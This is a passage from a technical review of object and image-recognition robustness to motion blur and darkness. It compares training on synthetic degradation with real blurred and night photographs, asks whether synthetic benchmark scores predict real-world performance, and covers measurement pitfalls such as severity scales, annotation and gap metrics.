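Blur augmentation did far better than deblurring, and adding deblurring to it lowered every score. Centring the boxes added about 6 points at the two longer exposures. The specialised networks scored highest on blurred images and kept the original accuracy on sharp ones. Squinting did no better than ordinary blur augmentation, even though it used the true blur kernel.

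Expanded boxes also appear to help. A detector trained on boxes expanded to cover the object's full path scored 38.4, compared with 31.4 for one trained on centred boxes of the original size. However, each detector was scored against its own kind of box, and larger boxes may be easier to match. The best choice also depends on the use, because a tracker may need to know where an object was at the end of the exposure, which neither kind of box shows.

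### Results on real blur

Sayed and Brostow then tested the detectors on the real exposures of RealBlur and the averaged video frames of GoPro and REDS. They treated DetectoRS's output on the matching sharp images as the correct boxes. Each cell gives AP50 on sharp images, then on blurred images.

| Method | RealBlur | GoPro | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 42.4 / 29.0 | 35.9 / 19.6 | 42.0 / 24.4 |
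| AugMix without shifts and rotations | 43.9 / 29.6 | 33.7 / 19.1 | 43.4 / 23.5 |
| Blur augmentation, centred | 40.9 / 35.6 | 32.4 / 26.5 | 37.0 / 29.2 |
| Short-exposure network, with AugMix | 43.2 / 36.3 | 34.9 / 27.9 | 39.9 / 32.5 |
| All specialised networks, with AugMix | 43.2 / 36.4 | 34.9 / 28.2 | 39.9 / 32.6 |
| Deblurring, then original detector | 31.5 / 28.8 | 10.6 / 2.2 | 40.6 / 31.8 |

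Training on synthetic blur raised the scores on all three blurred sets, by 5 to 7 points with ordinary augmentation and by 7 to 9 with the specialised networks. The extra training probably doesn't explain these gains, because the AugMix detector was also trained further, but without blur, and its scores on blurred images changed by less than 1 point.

Ordinary blur augmentation closed 60 percent of the gap between sharp and blurred scores on RealBlur, 64 percent on GoPro and 56 percent on REDS. It closed 84 percent on synthetic blur at a tenth of the full path, which lowered the original detector's score by about the same share as GoPro and REDS did. Most of the benefit transferred to real blur, but testing only on synthetic blur would have overstated it. The gap also narrowed partly because scores on sharp images fell, especially on REDS, where the detector gained 4.9 points on blurred images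 and lost 5.1 on sharp ones.

The short-exposure network alone did almost as well as the full set of specialists. It trained on milder blur and more sharp images, which seem to suit these test sets better than extreme blur does. The four-network system could still help with a camera that often produces very long smears. Centring the boxes added only 0.4 to 1.2 points, less than on synthetic images.

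Deblurring images before detection helped on REDS but not on RealBlur, where the gap between scores on sharp and blurred images shrank by 80 percent only because the score on sharp images dropped by 11 points. The GoPro figures look like a mistake, because the deblurring network had trained on GoPro and should have done well there. On another test set made from the same videos, it raised the original detector's score from 22.3 to 26.7.

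The study covers only one detector design, and detectors have improved a lot since 2020. Its synthetic kernels also leave out the separate blur of moving objects. *GS-RealBlur* (2026), which renders blurred views of static 3D scenes to train deblurring software, has a similar problem and compensates by pasting in real blurred patches of moving objects. Detector training could use the same method, as long as the bounding boxes cover the pasted objects.

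### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test uses football broadcasts. In *SoccerSynth-Detection*, Qin, Yeung and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors on real match images, then repeated the training with an equal number of artificially blurred copies added. They ran each experiment with three random seeds on two datasets. The table gives the mean COCO AP for players.

| Detector | SoccerNet, real only | SoccerNet, with blurred copies | SportsMOT, real only | SportsMOT, with blurred copies |
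|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58.5 | 59.0 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| YOLOv8l | 64.6 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 60.1 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Three scores rose and three fell, with an average change of 0.2 points. Adding simulated football scenes instead raised all six, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The weak effect of synthetic blur is consistent with the 2020 result, because real broadcast footage already contains motion blur and the detectors had less to learn from adding more. The test also scores blurred and sharp frames together, so the average could hide a gain on the blurred ones.

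Detectors may not need special training to handle moderate blur. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Autonomous Mobile Robots Using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a football robot's YOLO detector, which was trained on synthetic images without blur. The paper reports that the usual amount of motion blur in real matches didn't affect detection, but it gives no separate score for blurred frames.

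Stronger blur is a problem for legged robots. *LOVON* (2025) describes one whose YOLO detector repeatedly lost its target while the robot was running. Instead of retraining the detector, the developers used software that measures the sharpness of each frame and replaces those that are too blurred with the last good one. This increased the rate of usable frames by 25 percent. At the robot's top test speed of 0.7 metres per second and about 15 frames per second, it moves about 5 centimetres for each skipped frame. That is probably acceptable when walking towards a chair, but a fast drone would need a better method.

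Most other recent work tries to remove the blur before detection. Hu, Huang and Ishikawa (2026), in *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion*, sharpened drone video with a diffusion model that also uses earlier frames. This raised an RT-DETR detector's COCO AP from 21.5 to 35.1. The videos are real, but they added the blur with software. They also didn't test a detector trained on blurred images, so the gain doesn't show that deblurring is better than retraining.

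Even when sharpening helps on average, it can make detection worse on individual images. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) restored artificially blurred COCO images with a separate network for each type of blur. Restoration worsened the output of a YOLO11s detector, as measured by its training loss, on 7.8 percent of motion-blurred images and 24.7 percent of defocused ones. Pham then trained a program to decide when to keep the unrestored image. The program avoided about half of the harmful restorations across motion blur, defocus and rain, but gave a slightly lower AP than restoring every image (50.7 against 51.3). The only real degraded photographs in the study show rain.

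Two other restoration studies come closer to testing on real blur. *Degradation-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration via Latent Prior Encoding* (2025) annotates 3,000 images that cover six kinds of degradation, including blur, and runs YOLOv12 on the restored versions. Its blurred images come from the GoPro dataset, so the blur is only partly real. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) reports that restoring drone images recovered 73 percent of the COCO AP lost to synthetic degradation, and that restoration also helped on real degraded images. But in its examples, the real images are dark and the motion blur is synthetic. Neither study compares restoration with training the detector on blur.

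### Is the evidence stronger than for low light?

The evidence that synthetic training carries over to real images is weaker for blur than for low light. The main positive result for blur depends on one group, one detector design and automatically generated boxes. For low light, several groups using different detectors and methods have trained on synthetic darkness and tested on real night photographs with hand-drawn boxes. ExDark, a set of real dark photographs, has also become a routine test. For example, *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports results on ExDark and on real haze for detectors trained on synthetic darkness and haze.

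That result is still more convincing than the 2023 experiment with darkened images. Each blurred image is paired with a sharp image of the same scene, so easier scenes can't explain the gap, and the AugMix detector provides a partial check on the effect of additional training. Synthetic motion blur should help a detector trained mostly on sharp images, particularly if the blur is about as strong as the camera produces. A detector already trained on plenty of real blurred footage will probably gain much less.

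There is almost no evidence on whether training on synthetic defocus helps a detector with photographs that are really out of focus, and none of these studies measures it. Sayed and Brostow found that their detectors trained on blur also performed better on images with both motion blur and defocus, but the defocus was synthetic.

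## Whether scores on synthetic tests predict scores on real images

Many teams use a detector that is already trained instead of training their own. If they need one for night use but have no annotated night photographs, they can darken ordinary annotated images, run several detectors on them and pick the one with the highest score. This works only if the detectors that do best in synthetic darkness also do best in real darkness. Researchers check this by scoring many models on both synthetic and real perturbations and calculating how closely the two sets of scores agree. Most of these studies cover image classification, a few cover segmentation, and hardly any cover detection.

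### Correlation across models

If model $i$ scores $x_i$ on the synthetic test and $y_i$ on the real one, Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the models' ranks. For choosing a model, the ranks matter most. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets this as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test: the scores may differ from the real ones, but the order of the models should be the same.

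A high correlation doesn't show that training on the synthetic perturbation would help. The following AP scores are invented:

| Detector | Clean | Synthetic darkness | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 29 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 36 |
| B, retrained on synthetic darkness | 40 | 38 | 22 |

Across A to D, the correlation between scores on synthetic and real darkness is exactly 1, because each detector has a better backbone than the one before and a better backbone raises all three scores. The real score is always 0.7 times the synthetic score, plus 1. When the team retrains B on darkened images, its synthetic score rises to 38, and the same formula gives a real score of 27.6. But if B has only learned to handle the software's noise-free darkening, its real score stays at 22. A synthetic test that ranks A to D correctly can therefore still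 be wrong about whether retraining helps on real images.

Researchers can remove the influence of general quality by comparing effective robustness, the difference between a model's score and the score expected from its clean accuracy. This difference is zero for models A to D on both tests, so there is no variation to correlate.

### The dispute in image classification

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made this adjustment in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers. They compared effective robustness on synthetic perturbations with that on several sets of unaltered images. These sets included ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds; and ImageNet-Vid and YTBB, which consist of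 video frames.

The table gives some of their correlations. These correlations cover only models with extra training data or a method meant to improve robustness. They exclude the ordinary classifiers, which Taori and colleagues used to fit the prediction line.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid | YTBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all perturbations | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
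| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The average score over all synthetic perturbations weakly predicts scores on ImageNetV2 and doesn't predict scores on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic perturbations doesn't imply robustness to natural shifts. Of the methods they compared for improving robustness, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of the natural test sets, and it didn't help every model.

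Some single perturbations predicted better than the average, but these figures can change a lot with the implementation. The brightness row uses degraded images saved as JPEG files. When another version of the same brightness operator is applied without saving the images, the correlation with ImageNetV2 drops from 0.56 to 0.34 and the correlation with ObjectNet from 0.48 to 0.11.

Brightness also shows that a corruption can predict scores on real images without helping much as training augmentation. It was the best predictor for ImageNetV2 in the table, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on that set, practically no better than the −0.36 of the same network trained without them. However, ImageNetV2 is not a collection of overexposed photographs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on real overexposure.

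The training runs on blur are less informative. The network trained on defocus blur reached 31.9 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, down from 76.1, apparently because its training set contained no sharp images. A network trained on a mixture of noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression, however, gained 5 points of accuracy on the YTBB frames.

### Real blurred photographs

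Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, challenged this conclusion with a more direct test, also for classification. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 real blurred photographs from 100 classes. They then compared classifiers on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. The table gives error rates in percent. All but the last classifier are versions of ResNet-50.

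| Classifier | Clean | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| With self-attention | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Trained on adversarial images | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Trained with style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
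| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through a network that redraws pictures, while randomly disturbing the network's internal values.

Every change that lowered the error rate on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. Across the ten classifiers, the figures in the table give a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between the two error rates and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The classifier trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix did best, with an error rate on real blur 7 points lower than the original ResNet-50's. Better general accuracy can't explain this, because its error rate on clean images was slightly higher.

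The same classifier's error fell by 20 points on synthetic blur, nearly three times as much as on real blur, so the synthetic test did exaggerate the gain. It also made AugMix, an augmentation method, look clearly better than a larger network, ResNet-152. AugMix lowered the error on synthetic blur by 11 points and ResNet-152 lowered it by 7, but on real blur the reductions were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.4 points. With only 1,000 photographs, differences of about a point could be chance.

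The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they tested different kinds of shift. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet change which objects appear and how they are arranged, and there is little reason to expect training on blur or noise to help with an unfamiliar viewpoint. The real blurred photographs are degraded in the same way as the synthetic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own data. Their shopfront classifier, trained on North American images, had an error rate of 27.2 percent on images from North America and 56.7 percent on images from France. AugMix reduced the French error rate only to 55.4 percent, and the other augmentations raised it slightly.

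The video results of Taori and colleagues also fit this explanation. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression artifacts, and the correlations with synthetic blur were higher for video than for ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

### Augmentation helps most when it resembles the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed similarity as a possible explanation for the dispute and measured its effect on synthetic perturbations. They pass original and altered images through a trained classifier and average the change in its features, which gives one vector $f$ for each alteration. The distance between an augmentation method $A$ and a test perturbation $C$ is then

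$$d(A, C) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \overline{f(C)} \rVert$$

where $\overline{f(C)}$ is the average vector for the perturbation. The formula uses the closest example the augmentation produces, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. In a trial with impulse noise, the error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

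Mintun and colleagues combined nine simple image operations in all 512 possible ways, trained a classifier on small photographs with each combination, and tested it on 15 perturbations. For 12 of the perturbations, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training images to the perturbed images was above 0.6, so classifiers generally made fewer errors when the two sets of images were more similar. Brightness was an exception. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure represents brightness changes poorly because the effect varies so much from image to image.

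Training augmentations can resemble a benchmark's test perturbations even when the benchmark bans those perturbations from training. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something very like motion blur, and in experiments, classifiers trained with such shifts did better on motion blur, but those trained on colour changes did not. Sayed and Brostow trained a detector with a version of AugMix that left out shifts and rotations, and its scores on real blurred images barely changed, possibly because AugMix without shifts contains little that resembles blur.

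Mintun and colleagues also built a new set of ten perturbations to test how far the gains carry over. These are as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible but about as hard for an ordinary classifier. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
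| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, improved on standard training by 8.8 points, about the same as AugMix's 8.9. On the new perturbations, Patch Gaussian's advantage fell to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. A good score on one synthetic benchmark can therefore reflect a narrow resemblance between the augmentation and that benchmark. Broader augmentation carried over better, but this experiment tested only transfer from some synthetic perturbations to others. It is plausible but unproven that the same pattern holds for real darkness or blur.

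### Choosing perturbations that predict better

The choice of perturbations also affects how well a benchmark predicts scores on real images. Laugros and colleagues, who studied how perturbations overlap, found that ImageNet-C gives more weight to blur and noise than to lighting. Four classifiers designed for robustness cut their corruption error by 10 to 22 points on noise, blur and pixelation, but by only 5 to 10 points on the remaining perturbations, which include brightness and contrast.

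Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, designed better-balanced benchmarks for classification. They measured the overlap between 40 perturbations and sorted them into six groups. Five have a clear theme: shifts and rotations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour changes. They then measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost under each perturbation. Losses under two perturbations from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different groups. A classifier's score on blur is therefore generally a poor predictor of its score on lighting changes.

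Next, they drew thousands of random benchmarks from the groups and correlated scores on each with scores on five sets of natural images. The table gives the average correlations by benchmark composition.

| Benchmark | Number of perturbations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, three perturbations from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| Six groups, one from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| Six groups, three from each | 18 | 0.748 |
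| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Covering more groups helped even when the number of perturbations stayed the same. Adding more perturbations per group helped a little further. The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest, and ImageNet-C remained the better predictor for ImageNetV2 (0.857 against 0.785). None of the five natural sets is about blur or darkness, so the results don't show which perturbations best predict performance at night.

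Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.857, while Taori and colleagues found 0.25 for nearly the same comparison. The figures probably differ because Laugros and colleagues correlate plain losses of accuracy and include ordinary classifiers. A stronger classifier tends to lose less accuracy on both tests, which raises the correlation. Taori and colleagues subtract the effect of clean accuracy first. The higher figure is relevant to choosing among existing models, and the lower one to whether robustness itself carries over.

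### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

Among segmentation studies, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* most closely matches the conditions a car meets. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard synthetic perturbations at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in rain, snow, fog and darkness. The score is mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over classes.

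| Synthetic test | Real test | Pearson correlation | Variation accounted for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 | 58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic perturbations are a reliable substitute for photographs taken in bad conditions. That conclusion is too strong for night-time use, because the correlation for night is very low. They also correlate raw scores, so part of the 0.759 probably comes from better models scoring higher on both synthetic and real images.

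The low correlation for night is unsurprising, because the brightness operator lightens images rather than darkening them. It is therefore little evidence about whether synthetic darkening predicts scores at night. Brightening is also a mild perturbation, so a model's score on brightened images should be close to its score on clean ones. If so, clean scores probably predict night performance poorly too.

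Scores on synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did. The frost operator lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, which may hide detail in a similar way to real fog. The result could also be chance, since 15 perturbations and four real conditions make 60 possible pairs.

Snow is the best-matched pair, yet the synthetic snow does not look realistic to people, so visual realism is a poor guide to which tests are useful. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people overwhelmingly preferred the fog from a new program, but training detectors on it brought no statistically significant gain in detection. For crowd counting, *CrowdCC* (2026) adjusts synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. This checks the images' appearance, but not whether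 the ranking of models carries over to real images.

### What is known for detectors

A similar study of detectors would need many models, synthetic perturbations and real degraded images. DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 61 detectors and 25 synthetic perturbations, including low light, sensor noise and focus errors, but no real degraded images. The paper's claim that synthetic perturbations can stand in for real ones is based on its segmentation half.

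DetecBench shows a strong correlation between a detector's clean AP and its AP under the worst perturbation. Differences in overall detector quality would produce this correlation, so a comparison of synthetic scores with scores on real images would have to adjust for clean AP. Running the same 61 detectors on ExDark would provide the missing scores on real dark images.

Until someone does this, we can make a very small comparison using the three detectors that both Michaelis and colleagues and Mao and colleagues tested, though the two studies did not use identical trained copies. The table gives COCO AP.

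| Detector | Clean, 2019 | Synthetic (mPC), 2019 | Clean, 2023 | Real bad weather, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 25.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 30.3 |

Cascade R-CNN is the best of the three detectors on clean images, but Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 is slightly ahead on the synthetic test and is also the best in real rain, snow and fog. Choosing by synthetic score would therefore have worked better for these conditions than choosing by clean score. Three detectors are far too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with the segmentation study in suggesting that average synthetic scores give some indication of performance in real bad weather.

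Synthetic tests can also show gains that don't appear on real images. In Sayed and Brostow's blur experiments, sharpening images before detection raised scores on synthetic blur but not on the real photos in the RealBlur dataset.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested how well Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR find missing people in drone images. Its synthetic low-light operator darkens the image, adds shot and readout noise, and tints it blue. At the strongest setting, which leaves 4.5 percent of the light, none of the three detectors found anyone in either of two datasets. The result was nearly the same on 300 real night images, where only 2 of 759 people were detected. The synthetic test therefore predicted the collapse correctly, but it couldn't rank the detectors because they all scored zero.

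Vinaykumar and Kamasani then fine-tuned the detectors on milder synthetic darkness. At the strongest synthetic setting, the share of people found rose by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night images, possibly because the simulation was not dark enough. They describe even their strongest setting as a dim dusk exposure, and the training images were brighter still.

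## Problems in measuring robustness and transfer

Synthetic tests are easy to run, but their results can easily be misread. Two groups can test a detector at "severity 3" using blur of very different strengths, and a training method can shrink the gap between day and night scores by making the detector worse in daylight. Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix.

### One severity number, several strengths

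Becker and colleagues measured how much each operator in COCO-Degradation changes COCO images. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a typical difference between the original and altered pixel values. A lower PSNR means a stronger change, and a 6 dB drop means the typical difference has doubled. The table gives the PSNR in dB at each severity.

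| Operator | Set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur | image quality | no change | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Motion blur | ImageNet-C style | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Motion blur | image quality | no change | 32.4 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Brightening | ImageNet-C style | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
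| Brightening | image quality | 29.3 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Darkening | image quality | 36.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| Wrong gamma | camera faults | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |

At severity 3, the two versions of Gaussian blur have PSNRs of 22.9 and 27.4 dB, or typical pixel differences of about 18 and 11 on the 255-point scale. The strongest motion blur in the image-quality set changes pixels about as much as the weakest in the ImageNet-C set.

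The severity steps within a set are also uneven. The ImageNet-C Gaussian blur drops by 3.3 dB from severity 1 to 2, but by only 0.9 to 1.4 dB at each later step. The gamma fault's severities are out of order, with severity 1 stronger than severity 3 and severity 2 almost invisible.

Becker and colleagues recommend keeping the existing severities but publishing their strength as measured by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the clean and corrupted images. The measures can disagree, so one alone isn't enough. The strongest image-quality motion blur has an LPIPS of 0.302, which is closer to severity 2 of the ImageNet-C version (0.286) than to severity 1 (0.197).

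Measuring severity can also expose faulty software. Five of the 24 image-quality operators, including impulse noise, show no change at any severity, so every detector would seem perfectly robust to them. The mildest JPEG compression in the same set has a PSNR of 4.9 dB, which is hardly believable for mild compression; the ImageNet-C equivalent is 28.1 dB. The published SSIM figures also need checking, because the loss of similarity for Gaussian blur of nearly equal PSNR is 0.032 in one set and 0.393 in the other.

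All three measures require the undamaged original, so they can't measure how dark a real night photograph is. Physical units are more useful for comparisons with a real camera, such as electrons per pixel for darkness and smear length relative to the object's width for motion blur.

### Pixel change and lost accuracy

We still can't tell from a measured severity how hard an image is for a detector. In the 2019 tests by Michaelis and colleagues, pixel change (RMSE) was a poor guide, and SSIM was only slightly better. SSIM's correlation with the share of a detector's score that remained was 0.48, in the expected direction, which accounts for only 23 percent of the variation. The correlation for RMSE was 0.45. With 15 operators, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level, which requires a correlation above about 0.51.

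PSNR is RMSE on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same weakness. The mildest ImageNet-C brightening (21.7 dB) and the second-strongest defocus blur (21.4 dB) change pixels by almost the same amount, but only the brightening leaves most edges intact.

PSNR is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same operator, such as two Gaussian blurs, but not for comparing blur with brightening. Plotting AP against measured strength, with a separate curve for each kind of change, would avoid comparing different kinds directly.

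### Too few very dark photographs

Loh and Chan estimated that less than 2 percent of the images in major datasets were taken in low light, and very dark images are even rarer. Pais and colleagues studied how this scarcity affects testing, using a Cascade R-CNN trained on AODRaw, a dataset of RAW photographs with object annotations. They sorted the people in the test images into ten ranges by the mean number of electrons per pixel inside each person's bounding box.

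The detector scored about the same in every brightness range, with an mAP of 32 in the darkest (3 to 34 electrons) and 28 in the brightest (above 5,152). Pais and colleagues say the data contain too few people who appear very dark to show a failure, with fewer than 100 below 100 electrons. That count conflicts with their results table, which lists about 500 correct detections in each of three ranges below 96 electrons. Whatever the correct count, a range from 3 to 34 electrons is too wide to show where detection begins to fail.

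Pais and colleagues darkened RAW images of 500 well-lit people to a series of light levels, adding the noise that a real sensor would produce. They ran the series once with the camera's gain fixed and once with the gain raised to compensate for the lost light.

| Electrons per pixel | mAP, fixed gain | mAP, raised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 11 | 6 | 24 |
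| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

With fixed gain, mAP falls from about 30 at 1,000 electrons to 10 or less near 10 electrons, and the detector finds no people below 3.5 electrons. With raised gain, mAP is still 19 at 2 electrons. The drop therefore comes mostly from pixel values that are too low for the detector, and less from noise. Real cameras usually raise the gain at night, so the raised-gain results better represent ordinary cameras.

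Simulated darkness is only useful if the detector responds to it as it does to real darkness. To check this, Pais and colleagues paired well-lit people with people of similar size in real low-light images. They darkened each well-lit person to the partner's light level, matched the gain, and compared the detector's scores in three separate samples of 500 pairs. The real images scored 30 ± 2 and the simulated ones 31 ± 1. Simulated images without realistic noise scored 33 ± 1, and those with neither realistic noise nor matched gain scored 26 ± 1.

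The simulated and real scores no longer agree when the boxes have to be more exact. At an overlap threshold of 0.70, the simulated images scored 38 and the real ones 33. The check also covers only light levels found in the real photographs and simulations with matched gain, so it doesn't validate the fixed-gain collapse below 3.5 electrons. The pairing may also be flawed. The published formula minimises the signed difference in size, which would select the largest people in the dark images instead of the best matches. If the code does the same, the real set was easier than it should have been.

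The approach is still good, because a simulation that matches real photographs in the range where they exist is more believable slightly outside that range. A few hundred real photographs at 5 to 20 electrons would show whether the simulation still matches there.

### Boxes drawn in the dark

Pais and colleagues suggest that annotation could explain the disagreement at strict thresholds. Annotators drew boxes directly on the real dark images, whereas simulated dark images inherit boxes drawn on the well-lit originals. If the boxes drawn on dark images are less exact, the detector scores lower on real images even when its own boxes are right.

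*A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021) reports that experts labelled the same night scenes inconsistently. Glare around the headlamps led them to draw boxes of very different sizes, and they disagreed about the frame in which a vehicle first became visible.

Suppose one annotator draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a car, and another includes the glare and draws a box of 120 by 120 pixels around the same centre. The IoU of the two boxes is 10,000/14,400, or 0.69. A detector that reproduced the first box would pass only four of COCO's ten IoU thresholds when scored against the second. If this car were the only object in the test set, AP50 would be 100 and COCO AP would be 40.

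Dataset builders also leave out images that are too hard to label. According to *UG2+ Track 2* (2019), the DARK FACE team removed photographs too dark to see anything in, then labelled only recognisable faces. The researchers behind NightCity, a set of night street scenes described in *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020), chose frames without obvious motion blur. Scores on such datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles the darkest or most blurred images a camera records.

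Two people annotated each NightCity image separately, and a third compared the results and settled the differences. Annotators could also mark areas as invalid. A detection dataset could use the same process and report how often its annotators agree, since a detector can't be expected to match the boxes better than people match each other. It would be even better to draw the boxes on a well-lit image of the same scene, which DarkDriving's day and night pairs make possible for parked cars.

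### Gaps and ratios that mislead

The two common measures of robustness are the gap between clean and degraded scores and the ratio of the two. Both can improve while detection gets worse. The table shows both measures for the experiments with painted copies by Michaelis and colleagues, with scores in COCO AP.

| Test | Training images | Clean AP | Degraded AP | Gap | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
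| COCO-C | originals | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| COCO-C | painted copies | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6 |
| COCO-C | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9 |
| BDD100K, night | originals | 30.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 71.7 |
| BDD100K, night | painted copies | 24.0 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 70.0 |
| BDD100K, night | both | 30.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 |

On COCO-C, the detector trained only on painted copies has the smallest gap and the best ratio, but also the lowest score on degraded images. Reporting only its gap reduction, 59 percent, would make it look like a major success. On BDD100K, training only on painted copies also narrows the gap and lowers the night score, but the ratio gets slightly worse, so the detector has become more robust as measured by the gap and slightly less robust as measured by the ratio.

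Anyone choosing a detector for night use should start with the night score. The gap and ratio help explain a gain, but a smaller gap is an improvement only if the night score has risen.

### Overlap between training and test perturbations

Researchers can measure how much a model benefits from training on the test's own perturbations by removing them from training and running the test again. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* for software that finds wrongly assembled products. Their test darkened some images and made the objects smaller in others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the software rates a random faulty product as more suspicious than a random good one.

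When trained with image changes similar to those in the test, the software scored 94.9 percent on clean images and 94.1 percent on the mixed test. Without those changes in training, it scored 93.2 and 92.5 percent. The perturbations lowered the score by almost the same amount in both cases (0.8 and 0.7 points), so little of the software's robustness depended on the overlap between training and test changes. A detection study could include the same control with one extra training run.

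Leaving the test perturbations out of training may not be enough to make a test fair. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection*, Danish, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a Faster R-CNN on sunny daytime driving images together with copies altered by blur, noise, brightness and other changes. They left out weather effects to keep their weather test fair. AP50 rose by only 0.5 points, from 38.9 to 39.4, on real images of clear nights, but on images with simulated rain it rose by 7.0 points at dusk and 6.3 at night.

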